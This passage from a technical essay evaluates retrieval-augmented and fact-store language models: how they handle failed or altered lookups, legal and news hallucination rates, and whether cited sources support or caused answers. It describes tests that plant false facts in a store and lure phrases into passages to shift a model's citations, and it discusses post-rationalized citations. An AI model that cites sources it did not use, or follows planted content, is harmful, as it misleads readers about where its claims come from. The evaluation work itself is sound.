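Here *m* is the number of equally likely answers, and *I* is the number of bits the model has about the right one. Suppose a model has no information about some people's birthdays, so *I* is 0 and *m* is 365. The fraction is then 1 / 8.5, or about 12%. If the model answers 95% of the questions, at least 83% of all its responses must be wrong, however long it reasons. It can reduce that percentage only by abstaining more often or by getting the information from another source.

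The right remedy therefore depends on the model's size. In Calderon and colleagues' test, the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. The existing LMLM and Co-LMLM networks are smaller than either, so a store of facts addresses their main problem. For the largest models, a store mostly duplicates facts already in the weights, although looking a fact up may still be more reliable than recalling it.

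The encoding tasks would also help check whether an externalized model still stores facts in its weights. Asking Co-LMLM trivia questions with its lookups blocked tests only recall. Giving it the original article up to the missing fact, with lookups still blocked, would be more likely to reveal facts it had stored but couldn't recall when asked.

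## Testing what happens when the lookup fails

A model that relies on a store also relies on each lookup going right. Most published scores come from stores that nearly always contain the answer. They leave open what the model does when the answer is missing, wrong or in conflict with its weights. A tester can find out by causing each failure on purpose:

1. Ask each question with lookups blocked and record the answer, which shows what the weights supply by themselves.
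2. Ask it again with the store intact, and keep only the questions that the system now answers correctly.
3. Change the store in one of the ways in the table below and ask once more.
4. Sort the responses into four groups: the model abstains, follows the store, repeats its answer from step 1, or gives an answer that appears in neither place.

| Failure | How to cause it | Good response |
|---|---|---|
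| Nothing found | Delete every entry that gives Napoleon's date of birth | Abstain, or give the date with a warning that no source supports it |
| Wrong entry found | Return the entry for Napoleon III instead | Notice the mismatch, then abstain or search again |
| Related passage without the answer | Return a passage about Napoleon's childhood in Ajaccio that has no dates | Abstain or search again |
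| Outdated or false source | Change the year in Napoleon's entry | Point out the doubt if the weights or another source give a different year |
| Knowledge conflict | Supply the new value of a fact that has changed since training, such as who leads a country | Give the new value |

A false source and a correct update both give the model text that conflicts with the information stored in its weights. The model can distinguish them only by other clues, such as the source's date or whether a second source agrees. A tester should therefore include both cases and vary those clues. With 400 questions for each type of failure, the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points.

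### Nothing found, or the wrong entry

Crespin and colleagues tested the first failure by making all of KARLA's lookups fail. The model didn't become more cautious. With a working store, the 0.6-billion-parameter version made 40.5 claims per biography, about 19 of them unsupported by Wikipedia. When every lookup failed, it made 40.0 claims, about 31 of them unsupported. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the number of unsupported claims rose from about 17 to 25. This is unsurprising, because training taught KARLA to continue from its weights after a failure token.

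Co-LMLM's errors on PopQA show how hard it is to tell the first two failures apart afterwards. In 32 of the 45 errors that Feldman and colleagues examined, the lookup returned nothing that contained the answer, but they couldn't always check whether the store held the right fact. Some of the 32 may therefore be search errors, which call for a better search method, and others may be gaps in the store, which call for more entries. Step 2 of the procedure avoids this problem by keeping only questions that the system can answer from its store.

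Forcing a lookup before the answer fixed 6 of the 12 errors in which the model had never looked up the fact it needed. The largest gain on any test was on T-REx, where forced lookups raised the 135-million-parameter model's score by 9.3 points, from 40.5% to 49.8%. On PopQA, the same model's score fell by 0.1 points.

Only one of this small network's 45 errors came from misusing a retrieved fact, so nearly all of them happened before the network wrote the fact into its text.

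### Passages that lack the answer

With ordinary RAG, a search nearly always returns something, but the passage is often on the right topic without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this failure precisely. A context is sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

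The definition doesn't require the passage to be true. A page that gives the wrong birth year for Napoleon is still sufficient for the question of when he was born, so checking for sufficiency doesn't catch false sources. This lets software apply the definition without already having the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human label on 93% of 115 pairs of questions and contexts.

Joren and colleagues report that models abstain less when they have retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. For GPT-4o the share fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any context at all makes a model more confident, and so more likely to make something up.

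The drop in abstention isn't enough to establish that. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and a model without sources is right to decline those. The pages that Joren and colleagues supplied for FreshQA were sufficient 77.4% of the time, so Gemini should have answered most of the questions once it had them. What matters is whether wrong answers became more common, and the results for a smaller model, Mistral 7B, include the full counts. Both datasets contain questions that require combining several facts, and the figures are percentages:

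| Dataset | Retrieval | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | No | 6.6 | 29.8 | 63.6 |
| Musique | Yes | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 |
| HotPotQA | No | 32.0 | 7.6 | 60.4 |
| HotPotQA | Yes | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |

On Musique, Mistral abstained much less with retrieval but gave slightly fewer wrong answers, because the retrieved text helped it correctly answer many questions it had abstained on or got wrong without retrieval. On HotPotQA, it abstained slightly more with retrieval. Retrieval didn't increase fabrication on either dataset.

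The danger appears when the results are split by whether the context was sufficient. Joren and colleagues did this for the 115 questions with human labels:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
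| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |

Claude looked like the safest of the three models with sufficient context, when it was wrong on only 3.2% of questions, but with insufficient context it was wrong on 36.5%, more than twice GPT-4o's rate. A company that tested the models only with good passages would have picked the wrong one for a knowledge store with gaps. The insufficient group has only 52 questions, so the margin of error is 10 to 13 points. All three models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the ranking could reverse in the same way for newer models.

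A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers, because on the larger datasets models answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly, partly from memory and partly by guessing between a few options. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and the system declined when the two together predicted an error. Among the questions the models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10%.

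In one experiment, training a model to abstain worked badly. Mistral was fine-tuned on 2,000 Musique questions, with the answer replaced by "I don't know" in 400 cases where the context was insufficient. The tuned model abstained on only 2.2% of the test questions, compared with 11.8% before tuning, and gave wrong answers to 74.8%. A few hundred examples may also fail to teach an externalized model to abstain, although such a model has a clearer signal to learn from, because a failure token is easier to recognize than a passage that lacks the answer.

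### When the store contradicts the weights

Crespin and colleagues' altered-facts test measures how often a system follows its store when the weights hold a different answer. They picked 400 entities from four bands of popularity on Wikipedia and replaced all the facts about each one with those of another entity of the same type. Bulgaria, for example, received Slovakia's population, area and leader. Because all the new facts came from one real entity, they were still consistent with one another. The test has 1,072 questions about 52 kinds of fact, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the altered store.

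KARLA, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, followed the altered store on 96.1% of the questions. A Qwen 3 model of the same size with the altered facts pasted into its prompt, which is a form of RAG, followed them on 87.3%. Crespin and colleagues also tried to train the new facts into the weights, which took hundreds of training steps even for the larger models. The results by popularity are more revealing than the averages:

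| Popularity of the entity | KARLA | RAG with the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 97.3 | 89.1 |
| Second quarter | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| Third quarter | 95.6 | 92.3 |
| Highest quarter | 95.6 | 77.8 |

Popularity matters because a model memorizes best what appears most often in its training data. The weights hold little about an obscure village, so little in them conflicts with the pasted text. For a well-known country, they hold a strongly learned answer, which the model may give even when the prompt contains a different one. Each quarter has roughly 270 questions, so the margin of error for RAG is at most 5 points. The fall to 77.8% is therefore real, but the differences between the other three quarters could be chance.

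PopQA's obscure subjects are therefore a poor place to look for knowledge conflicts. Conflicts are most likely with famous subjects whose facts change, such as presidents, champions and chief executives, and people also ask about these subjects most.

Two of the RAG errors show the difference between ignoring the store and inventing an answer. Asked what people from Bulgaria are called, the model answered "Bulgarians", although the pasted facts gave a word for Slovaks. Asked when Bulgaria was created, it answered January 1, 1946. The altered store had January 1, 1993, and Crespin and colleagues note that the model's date doesn't match the real one either.

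In KARLA, the software writes the stored value straight into the sentence, so that value doesn't compete with the one the network would have generated. Most of the remaining errors came from querying the wrong relation or picking the wrong entity. The 96.1% therefore mainly measures how well KARLA forms its queries.

The test also measures whether a model follows the facts it is given, rather than whether its answer is true. The facts supplied for Bulgaria gave Slovak as the official language and "Travel in Slovakia - Good idea" as the national slogan. A careful person would suspect that two files had been mixed up, and "Bulgarians" is the correct answer in the real world. The mechanism that lets an operator correct KARLA immediately also passes on any mistake in the knowledge base. The size of RAG's disadvantage is also uncertain, because Crespin and colleagues acknowledge that it depends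 on how they worded the prompt. The prompt told the model to answer from the retrieved context, but not what to do if that context conflicted with what the model had learned.

### Correct notes that models ignore or misapply

AI agents increasingly keep notes about users and past tasks, and software later adds the relevant ones to the prompt. In *TASK Memory*, Zhao and Wu (2026) studied how models fail even when a correct note is in the prompt. They tested five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on standard sets of altered facts, and found three kinds of error.

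Models sometimes gave the old fact even with the note. This happened on 4.9 to 46.3% of the questions where the same model gave the old fact without the note, depending on the model and the dataset. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had the highest rate.

Models also applied notes to the wrong subject. After reading that one company has moved to Oslo, for instance, a model might place a different company there too. Zhao and Wu asked about other subjects that the models had described correctly without a note. With the note in the prompt, the models wrongly gave the note's answer in 5.3 to 24.3% of cases on one dataset, compared with less than 1% without it. Crespin and colleagues asked only about entities whose facts they had changed, so their test can't detect this error. A tester should also ask about similar subjects whose facts haven't changed.

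The third error is answering from an old note. When the store kept both the old and the new version of a fact, 53% of one model's answers about revised facts gave the old version.

Ignoring notes and misapplying them are opposite errors, so a general instruction to trust the notes can't fix both. Zhao and Wu tried a general push towards the notes by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's hidden states. For Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, the rate of misapplied notes rose from 39.2% to 43.5% on a broader set of questions that included some the model couldn't answer by itself. Their own method first checks whether the question is about the subject of the note, then pushes the model towards the note if it is, and away from it if it isn't. The rate of misapplied notes fell to 7.5%, and the rate of ignored notes fell to 1.5% or less for all five models.

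Old notes have a simpler remedy, which is to retire the old version when a new one arrives. In a development test with ordinary retrieval, this cut outdated answers from 50.7% to 0.7%. An operator correcting a store should therefore replace the wrong entry, because if the right one is only added beside it, the model may use either.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy RAG systems that came with promises about hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its assistant, Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations in its research tool "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these promises with more than 200 legal questions. They registered the questions before running them, so they couldn't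 drop unfavourable ones later, and reviewed the answers by hand.

A response counts as a hallucination if it contains false information or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement. It counts as incomplete if the tool refuses to answer or gives no proper source for its claims. By these definitions, Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its responses were incomplete. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

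Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its complete answers and Westlaw's tool in 44%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on 17% of all questions, but it gave complete answers to fewer than 40% of them, so it hallucinated in more than 42% of its complete answers. Its rate across all questions is similar to that of Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a usable answer.

The examples that Magesh and colleagues print match several of the failures in the procedure. Lexis+ AI relied on an outdated source when it applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's mistaken premise about Justice Ginsburg and the decision that legalized same-sex marriage, which she had in fact joined. (The Lexis+ AI and Practical Law examples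 come from trial runs and don't count towards the rates.)

Law is a hard test for retrieval because relevance depends on more than wording. A search that compares texts can easily return a decision that discusses the right topic but has been overruled or comes from the wrong state. Such a decision often counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition, and a model that follows it will give a clear but wrong answer.

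LexisNexis's promise could be literally true despite these results, because it covers only whether the linked citations lead to real documents, while the study also counts real documents that don't support the claim. infoDOCKET's *New findings AI on trial legal models hallucinate* (2024) records that Thomson Reuters issued a statement within a day of the study's release in May 2024. The first version had tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's research tool. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) called this an apples-to-oranges comparison because the two products differ significantly in what they can do. The objection was fair, but when Magesh and colleagues added the Westlaw tool in June, it hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal products.

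Magesh and colleagues wrote the questions to expose weaknesses, so these rates don't describe everyday use. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises lawyers to read the study with caution because it appears to cover older versions of the products than those now on sale. The study is still good evidence against the general claim that connecting a model to a trusted database eliminates hallucination.

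### News questions and web search

Two of the same researchers, Mirac Suzgun and Daniel Ho, have since worked on a larger test of assistants that search the open web. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC News stories over two weeks in February 2026, with the help of Gemini 3 Flash. The stories came from six BBC services in six languages, and six assistants answered the questions soon after publication. On four of the days, they also gave four of the assistants 100 English questions that contained a false premise. All figures are percentages:

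| Assistant | Ordinary questions: correct | False premise: noticed | False premise: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 80 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | not tested | not tested |

Web search works well for well-phrased questions about recent news, but the multiple-choice format inflates the assistants' scores. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. The ordinary questions also had no option to decline, so we can't tell from them whether an assistant would have abstained.

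Most of the errors came from the search. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify all 1,497 errors:

- In 38.8%, the assistant found nothing relevant or not enough.
- In 32.7%, it found a source on the right topic with different details.
- In 8.2%, it had relevant evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs.
- In 3.3%, it found the right source and misread it.

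The rest were mostly formatting problems and mix-ups between people or places. All three classifiers agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the shares are approximate. Still, the first two groups make up 71.5% of the total, and the commercial assistants, like tiny Co-LMLM, fail mostly at retrieval.

Some answers in the second group may be true. A BBC story in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources put the figure at 10 to 12%. An assistant that relied on the English sources was marked wrong, although the test doesn't establish which figure is right. This happened often with Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89 to 91% for the other five languages. For questions in Hindi, the assistants cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site.

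Access to sources also affects the results. The BBC tries to keep AI companies from copying its pages, and Claude and the two OpenAI models almost never cited it. Some lookups may therefore have failed because a company respected those restrictions rather than because its search engine was poor.

The questions with false premises test a failure that starts with the user's question instead of the store. One story described the nine people who died in an avalanche, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. One of the options repeated the description of the dead. The right choice was "Insufficient information to answer", which GPT-5 picked for 19% of such questions, barely more than the 17% expected from guessing among six options. It accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

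Noticing a false premise did not reliably lead to a correct answer. Claude pointed out the false premise in 78% of cases but chose the right option in only 46%, while Grok noticed fewer false premises and chose correctly more often. With 100 questions per assistant, the margins of error are up to 10 points, so these gaps are too large to be chance. A tester should record the explanation as well as the final answer, because Claude's full response may include a warning that its final choice leaves out.

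## Testing whether a cited source explains the answer

A citation can mislead readers about where an answer came from in two ways. Sometimes the source doesn't support the claim, as happened with the legal research tools, and a reader can discover this by opening the link. In other cases the source supports the claim, but the model took the fact from its weights and added the citation afterwards, which a reader can't discover by reading the source.

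Tracing an answer to its source is one of three parts of transparency. The other two, reading the stored facts and understanding the computation, need separate tests.

### Reading 240 million entries

Anyone can open Co-LMLM's default store, but its roughly 240 million entries would take 38 years to read at one every five seconds without a break. In practice, people can search for particular entries or check a random sample.

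Searching the store suits a specific question, such as whether it still holds a former customer's address. Sampling estimates the overall error rate but is poor at detecting rare errors. If a reviewer finds no errors in *n* random entries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 entries, that limit is about 0.3%, or 720,000 wrong entries in a store of this size.

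Co-LMLM's entries are exact copies of text from their sources, so the annotator can't have garbled them, but an entry is still false if its source is. In Feldman and colleagues' annotation check, 10.9% of the annotations marked a duplicate or something that wasn't really a fact. At that rate, about 26 million entries are of little use.

Triples are easier for software to check. YAGO, the larger of KARLA's two knowledge bases, has 109 million facts sorted under fixed relations, so a short program could list every person whose date of death comes before their date of birth. The same check is harder in LMLM's database, which has millions of differently worded relations, and harder still in Co-LMLM's, where an entry may be just a date. But a Co-LMLM entry links to its source article, while a fact that KARLA retrieves leads only to a knowledge base entry.

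### Citations that don't support their claims

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, sets out three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's intended use. A working link shows only that the source exists.

Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to test whether cited sources support medical answers. They put 800 common medical questions to seven language models. Their software split the answers into single statements and checked each one against the pages cited for it, covering about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that, in these tests, the cited sources did not fully support 50 to 90% of the responses, and about 30% of individual statements lacked support even for GPT-4o with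 web search.

The figure for whole responses looks worse partly because one unsupported statement fails the whole response. If a response makes ten statements and each independently has a 93% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. The figure for single statements better indicates how far a reader can trust any one citation.

Newer models have nearly stopped citing pages that don't exist, but the support is still patchy. Staff at the consulting firm PwC had 14 models write research reports with web search, and then checked the citations automatically. The table shows some of the results that Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, report, as percentages:

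| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

More searching made models' citations less likely to support their claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool use from 2 calls to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported its claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline.

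These scores are probably too low. The scoring applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model can lose credit for a sentence the citation was not meant to support. Longer reports may contain more such sentences, which could explain part of the drop. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to models having too much material to combine.

Citation accuracy also depends on how a study treats partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers in answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. Citation accuracy is therefore 37% if only full support counts, or 84% if partial support counts too. A different grading model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. The treatment of partial support may help explain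 why other figures are much higher, such as the range of 78% (OpenAI's Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search) that *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes from another test.

The page that supports a claim may also be one the reader never sees. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims were supported by a different citation in the same response, and others by search results that the response didn't cite. Some had no support in any of the pages and probably came from the model's weights.

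### When a source agrees but didn't cause the answer

Attribution links a statement to a source that supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for faithful attribution: the model must have retrieved the document, and the document must both support the statement and have helped cause it.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and a search returns one document that says it is Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already has the answer in its weights may write "Berlin" and then attach a document as a citation, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The citation is obviously wrong if the model picks the nightlife document, but if it picks the other one, the result is identical to that of a model that read the document and copied the answer.

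An unfaithful citation matters to an operator who corrects a document and expects the answers to change. It also matters to an investigator tracing a wrong answer, who may waste time correcting a source the model never used. It does no harm to someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany, as long as the document is right.

The basic test is to remove the source and see whether the answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses this as a score:

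score = P(claim | document present) − P(claim | document removed)

The first term is the probability that the model makes the claim with the document in its input, and the second is the probability without it. A score near 1 means the claim depends on the document, and a score near 0 means the model would have made it anyway.

A score near 0 doesn't prove that the model ignored the document, though. Suppose a tester asks a model for Napoleon's year of birth 100 times with each of four versions of the retrieved passage, and gets these invented results:

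| Passage in the model's input | Answers "1769" | Answers "1771" | Other, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, which gives 1769 | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| An unrelated detail changed | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Removed | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Year changed to 1771 | 35 | 63 | 2 |

When the passage gives a false year, the model repeats it in 63 runs out of 100, so it usually copies the year from the passage when there is one and relies on its weights when there isn't. Yet the removal score is only 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, which suggests that the passage hardly mattered. *The Deterministic Horizon* accepts a citation only if removing the source would change the answer, so this citation fails even though the model probably used the passage. The removal test also misses a source when a second passage gives the same fact.

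Changing the fact is therefore the more revealing test for famous subjects. Like removal, it can understate the passage's influence, because the 35 answers of "1769" may come from a model that processed the new year but favored the one stored in its weights. The row with an unrelated change is a control, which shows that editing the passage doesn't by itself change the answer. For an obscure fact, such as Matija Radović's number of games, removing the passage is usually enough, since the model can't answer from its weights alone.

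### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues ran a narrower test of whether a model changes its citation when the cited words also appear in another passage. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The model answered questions that people had typed into Google, using five passages for each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens long, added it to the end of another passage, and asked the question again.

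A phrase like "Emperor penguin" added to the end of an unrelated text doesn't support an answer, so a model that cites the text for that phrase is probably just matching words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

The paper's summary restates this result as a claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats the figure as a finding about current RAG systems in general. The experiment supports neither claim, because it measured how often citations moved after the researchers planted a lure, and it tested only one model, from 2024. The percentages also appear to exclude the 30 to 37% of cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. Including those cases lowers the 57% to roughly 36 to 40%.

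Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

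This happened for 14.0% of the claims on the same kind of Google questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the rate for Wikipedia questions as about one citation in seven, but the combined rate for the three Wikipedia sets is 12.9%, closer to one in eight.

As a control, they ran the same test without the planted words and subtracted the result. In one version of the experiment, they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model had cited this passage in 100% of the old answers and cited it in 79 to 90% of the new ones, so the later rate alone does not show post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

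The planting test shows that four words can determine which source a reader sees, but it can't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A model that answers from its weights and then reliably picks the best-matching document would pass every time. A moved citation also isn't always a fault, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, because the altered passage contains the words of the claim and the prompt tells the model to rely on the passages.

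Training a model to find right answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None did measurably better than the original, and one did 3 points worse on the web-page questions. The test could have missed an improvement of a few points, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. Still, the result makes sense, because the reward didn't depend on citing the right passage.

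### Passage or weights: looking inside the network

Tests that change the input treat the network as a sealed box. *ReDeEP*, by Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025), looks at the internal numbers of Llama models as they answer from retrieved text. It computes two scores for each part of the answer. The context score *E* is high when attention layers draw on parts of the passage whose meaning is close to the word the model is about to write. The parametric score *P* is high when feed-forward layers change the prediction of that word a lot. A weighted difference then estimates the risk of hallucination:

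H = a · P − b · E

Here *a* and *b* are weights fitted to examples. Statements that the passage didn't support tended to have a high *P* and a low *E*. Sun and colleagues also strengthened the contribution of the attention layers and weakened that of the feed-forward layers, and the models hallucinated less. This intervention is better evidence of cause than the scores alone.

The name "parametric score" slightly overstates what the score measures, however. Feed-forward layers handle grammar as well as facts, so a large change in the prediction doesn't necessarily mean the model recalled a fact. The examples also separate supported statements from unsupported ones, but they don't show whether the method could identify a true, supported statement that came from the weights, the case a reader can't detect.

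van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the decision to cite in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They gave the model one short document and one question, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about Uganda's capital, and ran it again with a document that didn't help. Then they copied the internal numbers of single components from one run into the other. After each swap they measured whether the model had become more likely to open a citation than to end the sentence.

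The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The question was the same in both runs, but swapping the numbers at that one word between them could restore or prevent the citation. The numbers at the position of the answer were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide to cite in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

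Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers, which supports the idea that the two processes are partly separate. But most of this evidence comes from one model and questions about single facts, so a real search assistant may well work differently. When van Dort and Heuss tried the same adjustment on questions that need several documents, the model cited exactly the right ones in 2.4% of cases, up from 0.1%.

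### How much of an answer the externalized designs can trace

KARLA avoids most of this uncertainty for the facts it looks up. The software itself inserts the value from the knowledge base into the sentence and marks it, so nobody has to test whether the entry caused those words. Crespin and colleagues point out that a reader can check each marked span against one specific fact, which neither an ordinary model nor RAG can guarantee.

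The marked spans account for only 22% of the tokens in the YAGO test corpus and 13% in the biomedical one. These figures come from paragraphs that GPT-5 mini wrote around a few chosen facts, so the share could be quite different in text that KARLA writes freely, although Crespin and colleagues expect it to be comparable.

Tokens are also a poor unit for this purpose. Much of the remaining 78% or 87% is grammar, which needs no source, but some of it contains other claims. Almost half of the claims in the small KARLA model's biographies had no support in Wikipedia, even with a working store. Two more useful figures would be the share of factual claims that contain a marked span and the share of those claims that are true.

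A marked value can also appear in the wrong sentence. On the YAGO corpus, the four KARLA models used the same subject and relation as the reference text in 87 to 91% of lookups, and nearly all the mismatches were in the relation. Some of these were harmless, because more than one relation can fit. But if a model writes "Napoleon was born on" and then queries his date of death, it will insert a correct date that makes the sentence false. The marking is still accurate, so a reader can catch the mistake only by looking at the query.

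LMLM's queries are easy to check in this way. In the biography of Ko Itakura, anyone can see that the query "Joined Club Year" returned the name of a club instead of a year. Zhao and colleagues designed each lookup as an entity and a relation in plain words. A reader can check every step by eye except the approximate matching that follows.

Making the queries readable doesn't account for all of that difference. The variant passes its questions to a separate, general-purpose encoder, whereas Co-LMLM learned to search as part of its own training, so a better encoder might close some of the gap. Co-LMLM's own queries may also be partly readable. Since training matched each query with a written question, an auditor could compare a query with a list of candidate questions, such as "When was Napoleon born?" and "When was Napoleon III born?", and see which is closest. Feldman and colleagues don't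 report trying this.

All three designs leave the rest of the work to the model's weights. Suppose someone asks whether Napoleon or the Duke of Wellington was older. A model with a perfect store looks up their birth dates, August 15, 1769 for Napoleon and May 1, 1769 for Wellington. It then has to compare the months, since the years are the same, and infer that the man born earlier is older. If it answers "Napoleon", the answer is wrong even though every source is right, and nothing in the store explains the error. The network also selects which facts to look up, and a log of lookups can't explain why it selected those facts rather than others.

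### What researchers can see in ordinary models

Ordinary models are less opaque than advocates of externalization tend to assume. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that replaced parts of the network with a more readable imitation. The imitation's units, called features, often respond to one recognizable thing, such as a particular city or a type of grammatical error.

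Researchers found features in a language model that lead it to respond that it can't answer, and these features are active by default. When the prompt contains a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. With an invented name, Michael Batkin, the model still responds that it can't answer. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for known names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

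This plausibly explains some fabrications, since a name can be familiar enough to suppress "I don't know" even when the weights lack the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The finding also concerns the model's computation, which a readable store of facts doesn't reveal. But the method is laborious, and the researchers wrote that it gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

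Tracing is possible for ordinary models too, if their training text is public. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and searches trillions of tokens of training data for word-for-word matches within seconds. Its developers warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. A sentence with Napoleon's date of birth may match many pages, and the model may have learned the date from all of them or from pages with different wording.

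Other tools translate a network's internal activity into words. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues described activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. The oracles could recover some facts that had been trained into a model, even when its input text didn't mention them. An auditor could use such a tool on an externalized model to ask what a Co-LMLM query is about, or whether the network holds a date that it is supposed to look up. Because the translator is itself a language model and can hallucinate, its answers need the same kind of check as a citation, by changing the hidden state it describes and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match.
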